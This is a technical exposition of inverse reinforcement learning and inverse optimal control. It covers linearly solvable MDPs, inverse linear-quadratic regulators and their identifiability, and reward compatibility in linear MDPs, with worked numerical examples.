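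### Paying to change the odds

The class comes from Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, which aimed to make planning faster. The passive dynamics p(s'|s) are the next-state probabilities without any control. The expert replaces them with probabilities u(s'|s) of her choice, at a cost of

q(s) + Σ u(s'|s) log(u(s'|s)/p(s'|s))

The observer wants to infer the state cost q(s). The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of u from p, which is zero if the two are equal and grows as they differ more. It is infinite if u gives positive probability to a state that has zero probability under p, so the agent cannot make an impossible transition happen.

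*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives the example of a fair coin where heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average, and making tails certain costs log 2 ≈ 0.693. Biasing the coin to show heads 27 per cent of the time gives the lowest total cost, 0.380.

### Why the equation is linear

Because the expert minimises costs, v(s) now stands for the lowest expected future cost from s onwards, and a low v is good. Define the desirability z(s) = exp(−v(s)), and let G(s) = Σ p(s'|s) z(s') be its average under the passive dynamics. The expert chooses u to minimise

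q(s) + Σ u(s'|s) [log(u(s'|s)/p(s'|s)) + v(s')]

Since v(s') = −log z(s'), the bracket equals log(u(s'|s)/(p(s'|s) z(s'))). Dividing p(s'|s) z(s') by G(s) turns it into a probability distribution, so the whole expression is q(s) − log G(s) plus the KL divergence of u from that distribution. Only the divergence depends on u, and its minimum is zero, which gives

u*(s'|s) = p(s'|s) z(s')/G(s)

What remains is v(s) = q(s) − log G(s), or

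z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s'|s) z(s')

This Bellman equation is linear in z and no longer contains a minimum. It applies to first-exit problems, which end when the expert reaches a terminal state. At terminal states, z is exp(−q). If the process never ends and the expert minimises her average cost per step, c, the left-hand side becomes exp(−c) z(s). Then z is an eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, exp(−c), and only differences in v are meaningful.

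### From transitions to costs

Dividing the optimal transition probability u*(s'|s) by the passive transition probability p(s'|s) gives z(s')/G(s), where z(s') is the desirability of s'. G(s) is the same for all next states, so dividing the value for one next state by the value for another gives the ratio of their desirabilities. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) bases its inverse method on this relationship.

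Suppose the expert moves between A and B forever and, without control, would go to each with probability 0.5 from either state. The observer sees her go to A 80 per cent of the time and to B 20 per cent of the time, whichever state she is in. Dividing these frequencies by 0.5 gives 1.6 and 0.4, so z(A) is four times z(B), and v(B) − v(A) = log 4 ≈ 1.386. Her expected future cost, including the cost of control, is the same from both states, so the immediate cost of B is 1.386 higher than that of A.

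The two states must have the same observed probabilities because they have the same passive probabilities. If she went to A 90 per cent of the time from A and 70 per cent from B, no state costs could explain her behaviour. More generally, the ratio of z between two next states must be the same when computed from any state that can lead to both.

With a finite record, let a(s') be the number of recorded arrivals in s' and b(s) the number of departures from s. Dvijotham and Todorov's main algorithm, OptV, minimises

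L(v) = Σ a(s') v(s') + Σ b(s) log Σ p(s'|s) exp(−v(s'))

L is the negative log-likelihood of the record, without a term that does not involve v. The first part is linear in v and the second is a sum of log-sum-exp functions, so L is convex in v. It is not convex as a function of z, and Dvijotham and Todorov found that minimising it over z was slower and could get stuck in local minima.

L depends only on the counts of departures and arrivals, not on which departure led to which arrival. With 100 departures from each state, the 90 and 70 per cent in the last example therefore give the same estimate as 80 per cent from both states. The observer has to test the model separately, by comparing the observed transition frequencies out of each state with the fitted probabilities.

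Once the observer has v, the Bellman equation gives q(s) = v(s) + log G(s), plus c in the average-cost version. A second algorithm, OptQ, searches for q directly. This problem is also convex, but each step requires solving for z again. OptV avoids solving the forward problem. Dvijotham and Todorov call it the first inverse algorithm to do this, but Hotz and Miller had already avoided solving the forward problem for dynamic discrete choice in 1993.

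### Which constant remains free

Observed transitions determine z only up to a common factor. In a first-exit problem this factor cancels in log(G(s)/z(s)), so the observer recovers the cost of every non-terminal state exactly. The terminal costs are determined up to a shared additive constant, which one known terminal cost fixes. Suppose that someone in a room would leave at each step with probability 0.5 if she did nothing, but actually leaves with probability 0.8. Then z is four times as large outside as inside, and the state cost of the room is log(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.916 per step, whatever the terminal cost. The absolute level of the state cost affects her behavior because she can shorten her stay by incurring a control cost.

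In the average-cost version, the agent can't avoid a cost that is the same in every state, so an unknown constant c is added to every q. In the two-state example, the costs are c − 0.470 at A and c + 0.916 at B. A discount factor makes the Bellman equation nonlinear, but the inverse method still works if the observer knows γ. The observer then recovers γv instead of v from the transitions, so for γ = 0.9 the difference in v between B and A is 1.386/0.9 = 1.54. One constant again remains undetermined.

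As with a softmax expert, the observer must know λ to determine the scale of the costs. Here λ is the weight on the KL divergence.

### When the states are not connected

Dvijotham and Todorov state that the policy uniquely determines the cost and value functions. This requires all states to be linked through shared predecessors, the same condition as for state-only rewards in deterministic MDPs. It again fails for a random walk on a chessboard with no pauses. In a first-exit problem, a known terminal cost in each group of linked states also resolves the ambiguity.

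A state that the expert can never enter forms its own group, and its cost never affects her choices. If she could enter a state but never does in the recorded data, L keeps falling as that state's v goes to infinity, so v has no finite estimate there. Todorov simulated a car on a hill with 20 transitions from each state of a 101 × 101 grid, and could not infer v for states where no transition had landed. A transition with passive probability zero is impossible under the model, so if one is recorded, either p or the model is wrong.

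The observer also has to know p, and an error in p may not show up in the fit. If the true passive probabilities in the two-state example were 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, B would cost only 0.981 more than A. If they were 0.8 and 0.2, the expert would be following the passive dynamics, and both states would cost the same. These two explanations and the original one all fit her behaviour perfectly.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) objects that the method estimates a value function, which may not carry over to different dynamics. This applies to the value function v, but the state cost q can be reused. Suppose the passive dynamics in the two-state example change so that she stays where she is with probability 0.9. Solving the average-cost equation again with the same q raises v(B) − v(A) from 1.386 to 3.30, so the predicted probability that she leaves B is 0.75. Reusing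 the old v would give 0.31.

### The experiments of 2010

Dvijotham and Todorov compared OptV with three earlier IRL methods, by Ng and Russell (2000), Abbeel and Ng (2004), and Syed and colleagues (2008). The first test was a grid world with obstacles and a discount factor of 0.5. It was an ordinary MDP with one action for each neighbouring cell, and each action succeeded with probability 0.9, so it was not linearly solvable. All methods received the exact visit frequencies, as they would from unlimited data.

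OptV was the fastest method on every grid, and about 20 times faster than OptQ. Its value function closely resembled the true one, while Ng and Russell's rule for choosing a reward led to a very different one. The other two methods recovered the expert's policy exactly, but OptV's policy had a cost 6 per cent above the optimum on the grid of size 9 and 0.3 per cent above it on the grid of size 40.

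The second test, balancing an inverted pendulum on a 70 × 70 grid of positions and velocities, did belong to the class. The methods again received exact probabilities. OptV's policy was indistinguishable from the optimal one, with an average cost of 13.06, compared with 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's method and 57.21 for that of Syed and colleagues. The comparison favoured OptV because the other two methods had to use a discrete list of control forces, which contained only ten forces for Abbeel and Ng's method.

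The only test with limited data used 12,000 transitions from a pendulum that had to swing like a metronome. OptV did poorly here when it used a separate value for every state. A version called OptVA, which represents v with ten bell-shaped functions and adjusts their positions and widths, recovered v quite accurately. Its likelihood is convex in the weights of these functions but not in their shapes, so it needs a good starting point, which it gets by placing the functions where the expert spends most time. In all the tests, the experts were simulated and the observer knew the passive dynamics.

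### Softmax experts and discrete actions

Some softmax experts belong to this class exactly. Suppose each of the k(s) actions in state s leads with certainty to a different next state, the reward depends only on the state, and λ = 1. Choosing action probabilities is then the same as choosing next-state probabilities. The entropy of her policy equals log k(s) minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so she behaves like an expert with uniform passive dynamics and state cost

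q(s) = −r(s) − log k(s)

Path probabilities also have the same exponential form as in other deterministic softmax problems. Dvijotham and Todorov use this form to show that the maximum-entropy IRL algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues (2008), which had no stated underlying decision problem, inverts a linearly solvable MDP with uniform passive dynamics.

The match no longer holds when actions have fixed random effects. In the 51 per cent version of the two-state example, an expert who always aims for A reaches it with probability 0.51, the highest possible. An observer who assumes that she could have chosen any probability, with passive dynamics of one half each, infers that the state cost of B is log(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 higher than that of A. The observer would infer the same difference however strongly she preferred A.

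Todorov approximates an ordinary MDP by looking for a q and a p under which each discrete action, treated as a choice of u, has its original cost. This requires solving only linear equations in each state. In a machine-repair problem with 100 states and ten actions, the resulting policy cost 0.9 per cent more than the optimum, while a random policy cost 64 per cent more. The inverse version requires known action costs, and the number of actions must equal the number of possible next states. Neither version has an error bound. In the 51 per cent example, the equations give uniform passive dynamics and therefore the same wrong answer of 0.04. The 2010 grid world was a much easier case because an expert whose actions succeed 90 per cent of the time can nearly choose her next state.

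### Agents who do not set transitions directly

Garrabé, Jesawada and colleagues (2023), in *On a Probabilistic Approach for Inverse Data-Driven Optimal Control*, keep the convex likelihood but let the expert choose only among actions with given effects. Over a finite horizon, she minimises the state costs plus the KL divergence of the whole process from a reference process, which has its own policy ρ and transition law. Her optimal policy is

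π(a|s) proportional to ρ(a|s) exp(−D(s,a) − E[v(s')])

Here D(s,a) is the divergence of the true next-state probabilities from the reference ones, and v is the future cost from s' onward, including the cost of s'. v may change over time. If v is a weighted sum of known features, the negative log-likelihood is convex in the weights, even when the cost is not convex and the transitions are random and change over time.

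A convex problem can still have many solutions. If the reference process has the true transition law and a uniform policy, D is zero and the formula describes a softmax expert with λ = 1 whose costs depend only on the state. Unless the features restrict these costs, the observer can determine them up to a constant only if the rank condition for state-only rewards holds.

Garrabé and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum whose true cost was the squared angle plus 0.01 times the squared angular velocity. From 300 data points they inferred a cost of 3.3 times the absolute angle plus 2.03 times the absolute angular velocity. A controller that used this cost stabilised the pendulum, even though the two features couldn't represent the true cost. The expert also planned only one step ahead, so the observer didn't have to separate immediate cost from future value. A longer paper,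 *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems* (Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues, 2023), extends the method to continuous states and actions and tests it on real robots driving to a destination, with and without obstacles. It reports more accurate costs and much shorter computing times than two existing algorithms.

Other extensions widen the original class. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) generalizes the KL divergence to the family of Rényi divergences. Dvijotham and Todorov's *Linearly Solvable Markov Games* adds a second player and, according to its abstract, covers any noisy dynamical system.

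### Control through the same channel as noise

The assumption is most natural for physical movement. Consider a system whose state x changes according to

dx = a(x) dt + B(x)(u dt + σ dω)

where u is now a control force, ω is random noise and a(x) describes what happens without either, for instance through gravity. Over a short time h, the force shifts the average next state, and the KL divergence is h|u|²/(2σ²). This is the quadratic energy cost that control engineers often use anyway. Since the expert can only shift the distribution and not reshape it, the match with a linearly solvable MDP becomes exact only as h goes to zero.

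*Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) describes the key restriction as the requirement that force and noise both enter through B(x). An arm whose muscles are the main source of noise satisfies it fairly well, as does a boat that can push in any direction against choppy water. A car that can only accelerate and brake violates it if gusts push the car sideways. *Forward and Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based on Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Uchibe, 2016) reviews applications of linearly solvable MDPs to robot control.

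The method can go badly wrong when the agent can't control part of the state, such as the weather. If the state includes rain, the model assumes that a cyclist can make sunshine more likely by accepting a KL divergence penalty. Since she never does, the observer concludes that she doesn't mind the rain, even if she does. Checking the rank condition for state-only rewards would at least have alerted the observer to the problem.

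The penalty on control also depends on the noise. Halving σ quadruples the penalty for the same force, even though running more smoothly does not make a motor use more energy. For a single machine, this only changes the units of q, but an observer comparing machines with different noise levels has to correct for it.

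## Linear systems with quadratic costs

A quadratic penalty on control also appears in the oldest version of the inverse problem, which Rudolf Kalman posed in 1964. States and actions are vectors of real numbers, the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. The expert is exactly optimal, but her action is continuous, so its size shows how strongly she wants to correct an error. If there are as many independent controls as states and the observer knows the cost of control, the expert's behaviour determines the cost of every state. Most machines have fewer controls than states, in which case the observer usually cannot determine part of the cost but can still estimate how the expert will act.

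### The regulator and Kalman's question

The state x is a column of n numbers, such as deviations from a target, and u is a column of m controls. They evolve according to

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

where w is random noise with mean zero. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, so xᵀQx is a weighted sum of squares and products of the state's entries. Q never produces a negative cost, and R makes every non-zero control costly.

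An expert who minimises the average cost per step is called a linear-quadratic regulator. Apart from a constant, her future cost from x is xᵀPx, where P solves the Riccati equation:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

Her best control is u = −Kx, with the gain K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. The noise raises her cost but doesn't change K.

Kalman asked when a given stabilising gain is optimal for some quadratic cost. He studied a single control over an infinite horizon, and later researchers extended his answer to several controls. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (Li, Yao and Hu, 2018) divides Kalman's problem into deciding whether any quadratic cost makes the gain optimal and finding all the costs that do.

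With one state, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and R = 1, the gain is k = P/(1 + P), and the Riccati equation gives

Q = k²/(1 − k)

An expert who corrects 61.8 per cent of the error at each step has Q = 1. If she corrects 120 per cent, she overshoots, but the error still shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. The formula then gives Q = −7.2, so no admissible cost explains her behaviour. Small errors in k affect Q most when the expert is aggressive. For example, raising k from 0.95 to 0.96 raises Q from 18 to 23.

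Doubling both Q and R leaves the gain the same, so the observer has to know R to determine the scale. With several controls, the observer also needs their relative weights in R. If two separate tanks each have a heater, the two gains determine only the ratio of Q to R in each tank, not which tank matters more.

### Fewer controls than states

The gain K has mn entries, and the symmetric matrix Q has n(n+1)/2. With one control and two states, the observed K has two entries and the unknown Q has three, so K cannot determine Q without further restrictions.

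Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, give an example that we can read as a cart. Its speed changes by u, and its position changes by its speed:

speed(t+1) = speed(t) + u(t)

position(t+1) = position(t) + speed(t)

Suppose the expert's cost at each step is the square of her current position plus u². Her gain is then 1.25 on speed and 0.48 on position. Replacing her current position in the cost with her next one, which is position + speed, leaves the gain unchanged, because the two costs add up the same squared positions except at the start and end of the record. Any weighted average of the two costs also gives this gain.

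The general result assumes that R is the identity matrix I, A is invertible, the columns of B are linearly independent, the controls can steer the system to any state, and every motion eventually affects the cost. Zhang and Ringh prove that Q is not identifiable exactly when there are non-zero symmetric matrices ΔP and ΔQ with

BᵀΔP = 0

ΔQ = ΔP − AᵀΔPA

such that neither P + ΔP nor Q + ΔQ ever gives a negative cost. This is potential shaping with the potential xᵀΔPx. The condition BᵀΔP = 0 ensures that the current control can't affect the potential at the next state, so the new cost still has the form xᵀQx + uᵀu.

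The proof that the condition is necessary starts by rearranging the formula for the gain as K = BᵀP(A − BK). The matrix A − BK is invertible under the assumptions, so K determines BᵀP. Any two costs with the same gain therefore have the same BᵀP, and the difference ΔP between their P matrices satisfies BᵀΔP = 0. Subtracting one Riccati equation from the other gives the formula for ΔQ.

If m = n, B is invertible, so ΔP must be zero and Q is unique. If m < n and Q penalises every non-zero state, Q is never unique, because small enough changes keep all the costs non-negative. The number of free parameters is then (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2. Comparing the sizes of K and Q can understate this number. With two controls and three states, K has six entries and the symmetric matrix Q has six distinct entries, but one parameter remains free because the entries of an optimal gain have to satisfy a constraint.

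Zhang and Ringh ask whether every instance is ambiguous. Their conditions show that some instances with fewer controls than states are not. For the cart, ΔQ can only add α(speed² + 2 × speed × position) to the cost. If the true cost of the state is (speed + 2 × position)², adding this term makes the cost negative somewhere for every α except zero. However, a small extra penalty on every state restores the ambiguity.

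The hidden part of the cart's cost affects only some predictions. Changing the cart's friction or engine power leaves the relation between speed and position the same, so the two costs still lead to the same gains. But if the gearing changed so that each unit of speed moved the cart only half as far, the expert who is penalized for her current position would use gains of 0.94 on speed and 0.60 on position. With the other cost, (position + speed)², she would use 0.98 and 0.54.

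### Estimating the gain but not the cost

An observer can estimate K by regressing recorded controls on states, but this ignores the knowledge that K is optimal, and the controls may not be recorded. Zhang and Ringh's estimator needs only noisy measurements of the state, along with A, B and the covariances of the process and measurement noise. It considers all pairs Q and P for which

xᵀQx + uᵀu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) − xᵀPx ≥ 0

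for every state and control. This replaces the Riccati equation by an inequality that is linear in Q and P, so the search is a convex problem. For any such pair, the left-hand side equals

(u + K_P x)ᵀ(I + BᵀPB)(u + K_P x) + xᵀEx

where K_P is the gain calculated from P, and E is the amount by which the pair misses the Riccati equation. Neither term can be negative.

The estimator picks the pair that minimises the average of this expression along the expert's paths. The observer doesn't need to record the controls, because the recorded next state replaces Ax + Bu, and the observer can drop the term uᵀu, which is the same for every pair. The known covariances correct for the noise. The calculation uses only sums of products of measurements, so the optimisation problem doesn't grow with the number of recordings.

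The true pair makes the average zero. If the starting states vary in every direction, any other pair that does so must have the true gain, since otherwise the first term would be positive. Zhang and Ringh use this to prove that the estimated gain converges in probability to the true one as the number of recordings grows. Several values of Q can share that gain, and the data don't distinguish the true one from the others.

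The method was tested on a simulated rehabilitation exercise in which a patient turns a crank to move a pointer to a target on a screen. The state is the crank's angle and angular speed, and the control is torque. Each recording has 120 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the true cost is angle² + speed² + torque². Over 100 batches of up to 50,000 recordings, the average relative error in the gain fell in proportion to M^(−0.49), where M is the number of recordings, which is close to the usual rate of M^(−0.5). No real patients took part, and few clinics could collect thousands of recordings from one person.

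The patient's cost is not identifiable, because this example has one control, two states and a cost that penalises both states. For the crank, the conditions leave a large ambiguity. Costs close to (angle + speed)² and (angle − speed)² give the same gain as angle² + speed², after a tiny adjustment to the weight on speed. This is because angle times speed is the rate at which half the squared angle changes, so its total over a movement depends almost entirely on where the movement starts and ends. A therapist could use the estimated cost to predict the patient's movements, but not to conclude that the patient particularly dislikes moving fast while far from the target.

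### Restrictions that make the cost unique

The simplest remedy is to assume that Q is diagonal, meaning the cost has no products of different state variables. For the cart and the crank, every hidden change includes such a product, so a diagonal Q is unique once R is known. This assumption isn't enough for every system. If the second state variable only stores the previous value of the first, a penalty on either produces the same behaviour.

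Q can also be determined when the horizon is finite and known. *Inverse linear-quadratic discrete-time finite-horizon optimal control for indistinguishable homogeneous agents* (Zhang and Ringh, 2021) proves that Q is unique if the record covers at least n + 1 points in time. The proof again assumes that R = I, A is invertible, the columns of B are linearly independent and the system is controllable. It also assumes that the final state has the same cost matrix Q as the others. The cart needs three points in time, with two pushes between them. The last push can change only the final speed, so its gain determines the weights on squared speed and on speed times position. The gain for the first push then determines the weight on squared position.

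The observer doesn't even have to know which individual is which. Suppose the birds in a flock all have the same dynamics and cost and do not influence one another. Zhang and Ringh's finite-horizon estimator uses sums over the whole flock, which don't depend on the order of the birds, so a series of snapshots is enough.

As in other finite-horizon problems, the ambiguity returns if the terminal cost is unknown. Li and colleagues study this case in continuous time and show that each Q consistent with the expert's behaviour corresponds to exactly one terminal cost. Even when the terminal cost is known, very long horizons cause a practical problem, because the gain early in the task is almost the same as for an infinite horizon, and by the end the state may be too close to the target to provide much information. Zhang and Ringh suspect that this explains the numerical difficulties they had with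 finite-horizon problems.

The spread of a softmax expert's controls gives the observer additional information. In a linear-quadratic problem, her controls follow a normal distribution with mean −Kx and covariance (λ/2)(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹. In the one-state example with γ = 1 and λ = 1, a variance of 0.191 gives R + P = 2.618. Multiplying this by the gain of 0.618 gives P = 1.618, so R = 1. The observer can therefore infer R instead of assuming it, but still has to know λ.

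Observing the expert under a second discount factor can remove the ambiguity that this leaves when there are too few controls. Cao and colleagues give a result of this kind for linear-quadratic problems. For the cart, a penalty of 0.9 on the next squared position has the same effect as a penalty on the current one of 1 when γ = 0.9 and 1.8 when γ = 0.5. Observing an expert under both discount factors therefore reveals which penalty she faces, provided her cost contains no products of states and controls.

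The result doesn't extend to every system. Suppose the control changes the cart's acceleration one step later, its speed two steps later and its position three steps later. The expert's cost might put weights on the cart's current position and its next two positions, none of which her current control can affect. Two discount factors give two equations for these three weights, so one combination of them remains unknown. A third discount factor determines it.

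### Unknown dynamics

The methods described so far need A and B. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, replace them with recorded states and controls from a second system, which need not be identical to the expert's. They prove that this replacement is exact if the data are noise-free and the inputs vary enough. Their theorem does not bound the error for noisy data.

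They simulated a power system with one control and three states. Given the expert's exact gain, their convex programmes reproduced it with an error of at most about 10⁻⁶, while an iterative method from 2021 had an error of 0.74. When the supplied gain was off by 2.5, two of the programmes had no solution. Their relaxed data-driven version had an error of 1.57, compared with 3.62 for the older method. When the supplied gain was closer to the true one, the relaxed version's reported errors were 10⁻⁴ or less. These are hard to interpret because they don't specify which of the two gains they compared the result with. Either way, the experiment measures only how closely the methods imitate the expert. With Q penalising all three states and R fixed, the gain leaves three parameters of the cost undetermined.

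The relaxed programmes as printed also contain a mistake, since their matrix inequality forces Q to be zero or negative. Nguyen and Dao report positive weights for a related programme, so those weights can't have come from the printed constraint.

When the second system differs from the expert's, the gain needed to copy her motion may not be optimal for any cost of the form xᵀQx + uᵀRu. Nguyen and Dao therefore add a term 2xᵀNᵀu, which makes every stabilising gain optimal for some cost. This helps in designing a controller but doesn't reveal the expert's motives, because any gain K is optimal for the cost (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx), which is zero whenever u = −Kx. Similarly, the reward log π accounts for any softmax policy π.

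They also fit one cost function to a population of randomly altered power systems. At the level of variation used in training, the resulting controllers produced trajectories that were less scattered but slightly more biased than those from controllers based on the expert's true cost. A cost function chosen for robustness can therefore be more useful than the true one in some respects.

### Noisy nonlinear systems

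Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, drop linearity but assume that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the distribution of the measurement noise. The cost is a weighted sum of known features. Their method looks for weights and a value function v such that

cost(x,u) + γE[v(next state)] − v(x) ≥ 0

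for every state and control, with an average as close to zero as possible along the expert's path. This is the inequality from the linear-quadratic estimator with a general function v in place of xᵀPx. To exclude a cost of zero, they require the total of the left-hand side over all states and controls to be at least 1.

The method approximates v and the inequality with polynomials, so it needs averages of powers of the true states and controls. Measurement noise distorts these averages, for example by adding its own variance to the average square. Since the noise distribution is known, the observer can subtract these effects. Wang and colleagues prove that the average violation of optimality along the expert's path tends to zero as the number of recordings and the degrees of the polynomials increase. This does not prove that the weights converge to the true ones, because several sets of weights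 may make the expert optimal.

They did recover the weights accurately in their linear test, where Q was diagonal. In each of 100 trials, they drew the weights on position, speed and control at random and scaled them to length 1. With 256 ten-step recordings and measurement noise of standard deviation 0.05, the errors in the two state weights had standard deviations of 0.0065 and 0.0115. These dynamics allow no change to Q that keeps it diagonal and leaves the behaviour the same, so restricting Q to be diagonal explains the accuracy better than the theorem does.

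### Where a linear model is good enough

Linear systems with quadratic costs best match process control near an operating point. Wang and colleagues' second test system is an object that loses heat by convection and radiation. With their constants, each extra degree increases the rate of heat loss by about a third more at 375 kelvin than at 300 kelvin. So a linear model would work for a controller that holds the temperature within a few degrees, but not for one that also heats the object from cold.

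A linear system with a quadratic cost is also a reasonable model of a driver who keeps to the centre of a lane at constant speed, if she steers gently. She has one control and several states, so more than one cost can explain her steering unless the observer restricts which costs are allowed. At a higher speed, the same heading error carries the car further sideways at each step. Like the change in the cart's gearing, this can mean that costs which gave the same predictions at the old speed give different ones at the new speed.

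A linear model with quadratic costs is more plausible for small corrections around a target than for other human movements such as walking or throwing. The observer can test the model by checking whether the person's force doubles when the error doubles. Fatigue, learning or a change of strategy would make the feedback gain K vary between trials, and the observer would then estimate a mixture of the different gains.

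Limits on the controls can badly distort the inferred cost. In the one-state example, suppose Q = 1 but the expert can't push harder than 1. At x = 4 she would like to push with a force of 2.47, but can only push with 1. An observer who ignores the limit infers a gain of 0.25 and Q = 0.083, and concludes that she hardly cares about the error. The observer should leave out steps where a control is at its limit. Even that may not be enough if she plans around the limit, for instance by braking early because her brakes are weak. Her controls below the limit then don't follow u = −Kx either.

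## Linear MDPs for large state spaces

A linear system with a quadratic cost has infinitely many states, but a few small matrices describe it completely. Linear MDPs also have a compact description, but their states don't have to be vectors and their costs don't have to be quadratic. Each state-action pair has a short list of known features that determine its reward and the probabilities of its next states. The amount of data needed can therefore depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. If the expert is exactly optimal, this is enough to test whether a given reward fits her behaviour, but not to learn the whole feasible reward set. If she chooses actions by softmax, the features can also remove most of the ambiguity in her reward.

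### Transitions and rewards built from features

Let φ(s,a) be a known list of d numbers, and let the process last H steps. The MDP is linear if

P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s') and r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The lists μ(s') and θ are unknown and may differ from step to step.

Suppose a news app has a million articles. Each article comes with a few buttons, and pressing one shows the reader a random article from some mix of ten topics. The states are the articles, the actions are the buttons, and φ(s,a) lists the ten topic weights of a button. If the reader's reward is her enjoyment of the next article, her expected reward is the sum of her average enjoyment of each topic, weighted by φ(s,a). The expected reward is therefore linear in φ(s,a), as are the transition probabilities.

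Ordinary reinforcement learning is easier in a linear MDP because every Q-function is linear in the same features:

Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ + Σ φ(s,a)·μ(s') v(s') = φ(s,a)·(θ + Σ μ(s') v(s'))

The sums run over next states s'. With this linear structure, a learner needs only d numbers per step to know the value of every action in every state, and a trial in one state helps estimate the values in all the others. Without it, a trial in one state gives no information about the others, so the amount of data needed must grow with the number of states.

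Any finite MDP is linear if it has one feature for every state-action pair, but then d equals the number of state-action pairs and the linear form has no advantage over a table. In the two-state example, two features are enough to describe the transitions, one for actions that lead to A and one for actions that lead to B. With these features, the reward can depend only on which state an action leads to.

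### Why the feasible set still depends on every state

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that learning the feasible reward set takes a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states, even though a linear reward is specified by only d numbers per step. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the observer can ask what she would do in any state.

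Two of their examples show why. Both have two states, two actions and a single step, and the expert takes the first action in both states. In the first, the only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The reward is θ times this feature, so any θ from 0 to 1 makes the expert's choices optimal. In the second, the feature is 1 for the first action in one state and for the second action in the other, and 0 otherwise. The expert's choice in one state requires θ ≥ 0 and the choice in the other requires θ ≤ 0, so only the zero reward is feasible.

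If the expert in the second example had taken the other action in the second state, any θ from 0 to 1 would again have been feasible, instead of a single value. Now suppose there are a million such states, and the expert takes the action with feature 1 in all but one. An observer who asks about 1,000 states chosen at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the exception. The observer would then report the whole range, although only θ = 0 is feasible.

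Lazzati and colleagues generalise this by claiming that only the zero reward is feasible if, at every step, no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the other actions. The claim isn't quite right, because it pools features from different states. Suppose the expert's actions in two states have features 1/3 and 1, and the other actions have features 0 and 2/3, respectively. No threshold separates them, but any positive θ makes the expert's actions optimal in both states. Only comparisons within a state matter, as in Ng and Russell's inequalities.

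The observer can need fewer answers if the features of the expert's chosen actions vary smoothly from state to state. Smoothness of the features alone isn't enough, because she can still choose differently in neighbouring states. Suppose the features of her chosen actions change by at most L per unit of distance, and that two actions in the same state either have identical features or have features more than g apart. Once the observer knows her choice in one state, only one feature vector in each state within a distance of g/(2L) is close enough to belong to her chosen action there. He therefore needs only one answer for each ball of that radius, and the number of states is replaced by the covering number, which is the number of balls required to cover the state space.

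For states between 0 and 1, with L = 2 and g = 0.4, the radius is 0.1 and five balls are enough. With ten such coordinates, and distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, the same calculation gives almost ten million balls. In a continuous state space, there may be no positive g. Lazzati and colleagues also find this result unsatisfactory because the observer is still only reconstructing the policy piece by piece.

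If the observer already knows the policy and which states the expert visits, he only has to learn the transition law. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of exploration episodes that suffices is then of order

H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

for accuracy ε and failure probability δ. The number of states no longer appears. But no computer can list the infinitely many rewards in the set, and an observer of a large MDP will rarely know the exact policy.

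### Grading rewards by the expert's loss

In the example with a million states, let the process start in each state with equal probability. Under θ = 1, the expert loses 1 in the exceptional state, and therefore only a millionth on average. The feasible set excludes θ = 1 all the same, just as it excludes a reward under which she gets everything wrong. Lazzati and colleagues propose grading rewards instead. They define a reward's (non)compatibility with the expert as her loss under it:

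loss(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r)

Here J*(r) is the highest expected total reward any policy can achieve under r, and J_E(r) is the expert policy's expected total reward under r. The feasible rewards are those with a loss of zero.

They illustrate this with an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or some bad vegetable soup, and who chooses the muffin:

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Expert's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
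| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Muffin and cake swapped | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Preferences reversed | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly better than muffin | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes both the second reward, which is nearly right, and the third, which is badly wrong, but the loss distinguishes between them. It does not distinguish the second from the fourth, which is wrong about both the cake and the soup, because the expert's choice shows only that the muffin is her best option or close to it. A reward with a small loss can therefore be unsafe to act on. An agent that maximised the fourth reward would serve her the soup and leave her 2 worse off under her true reward, the largest possible shortfall.

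Losses also depend on the scale of the reward. Dividing the third reward by 200 reduces its loss from 2 to 0.01, and the zero reward always has a loss of zero, so a threshold is meaningful only for rewards of similar scale. Lazzati and colleagues also define a multiplicative version of compatibility.

### CATY-IRL

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes a candidate reward and checks whether the expert's loss under it is below a chosen threshold. It first explores the environment without using the expert's record or any particular reward. In a linear MDP, it does this with an existing reward-free exploration method, which collects enough data to plan well for any reward chosen later. The same data can therefore be used for both planning and IRL.

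Given a candidate reward, the algorithm then estimates the expert's return under it. For a linear reward, this requires only the average features of her actions at each step, multiplied by θ. The algorithm also uses the exploration data to estimate the highest return any policy could achieve. It accepts the reward if the second estimate exceeds the first by no more than the threshold.

The number of states no longer matters because the observer doesn't need to know what the expert does in each one. In the news app example, ten averages per step determine the reader's expected total reward under every linear reward function, even though she will never see most of the million articles.

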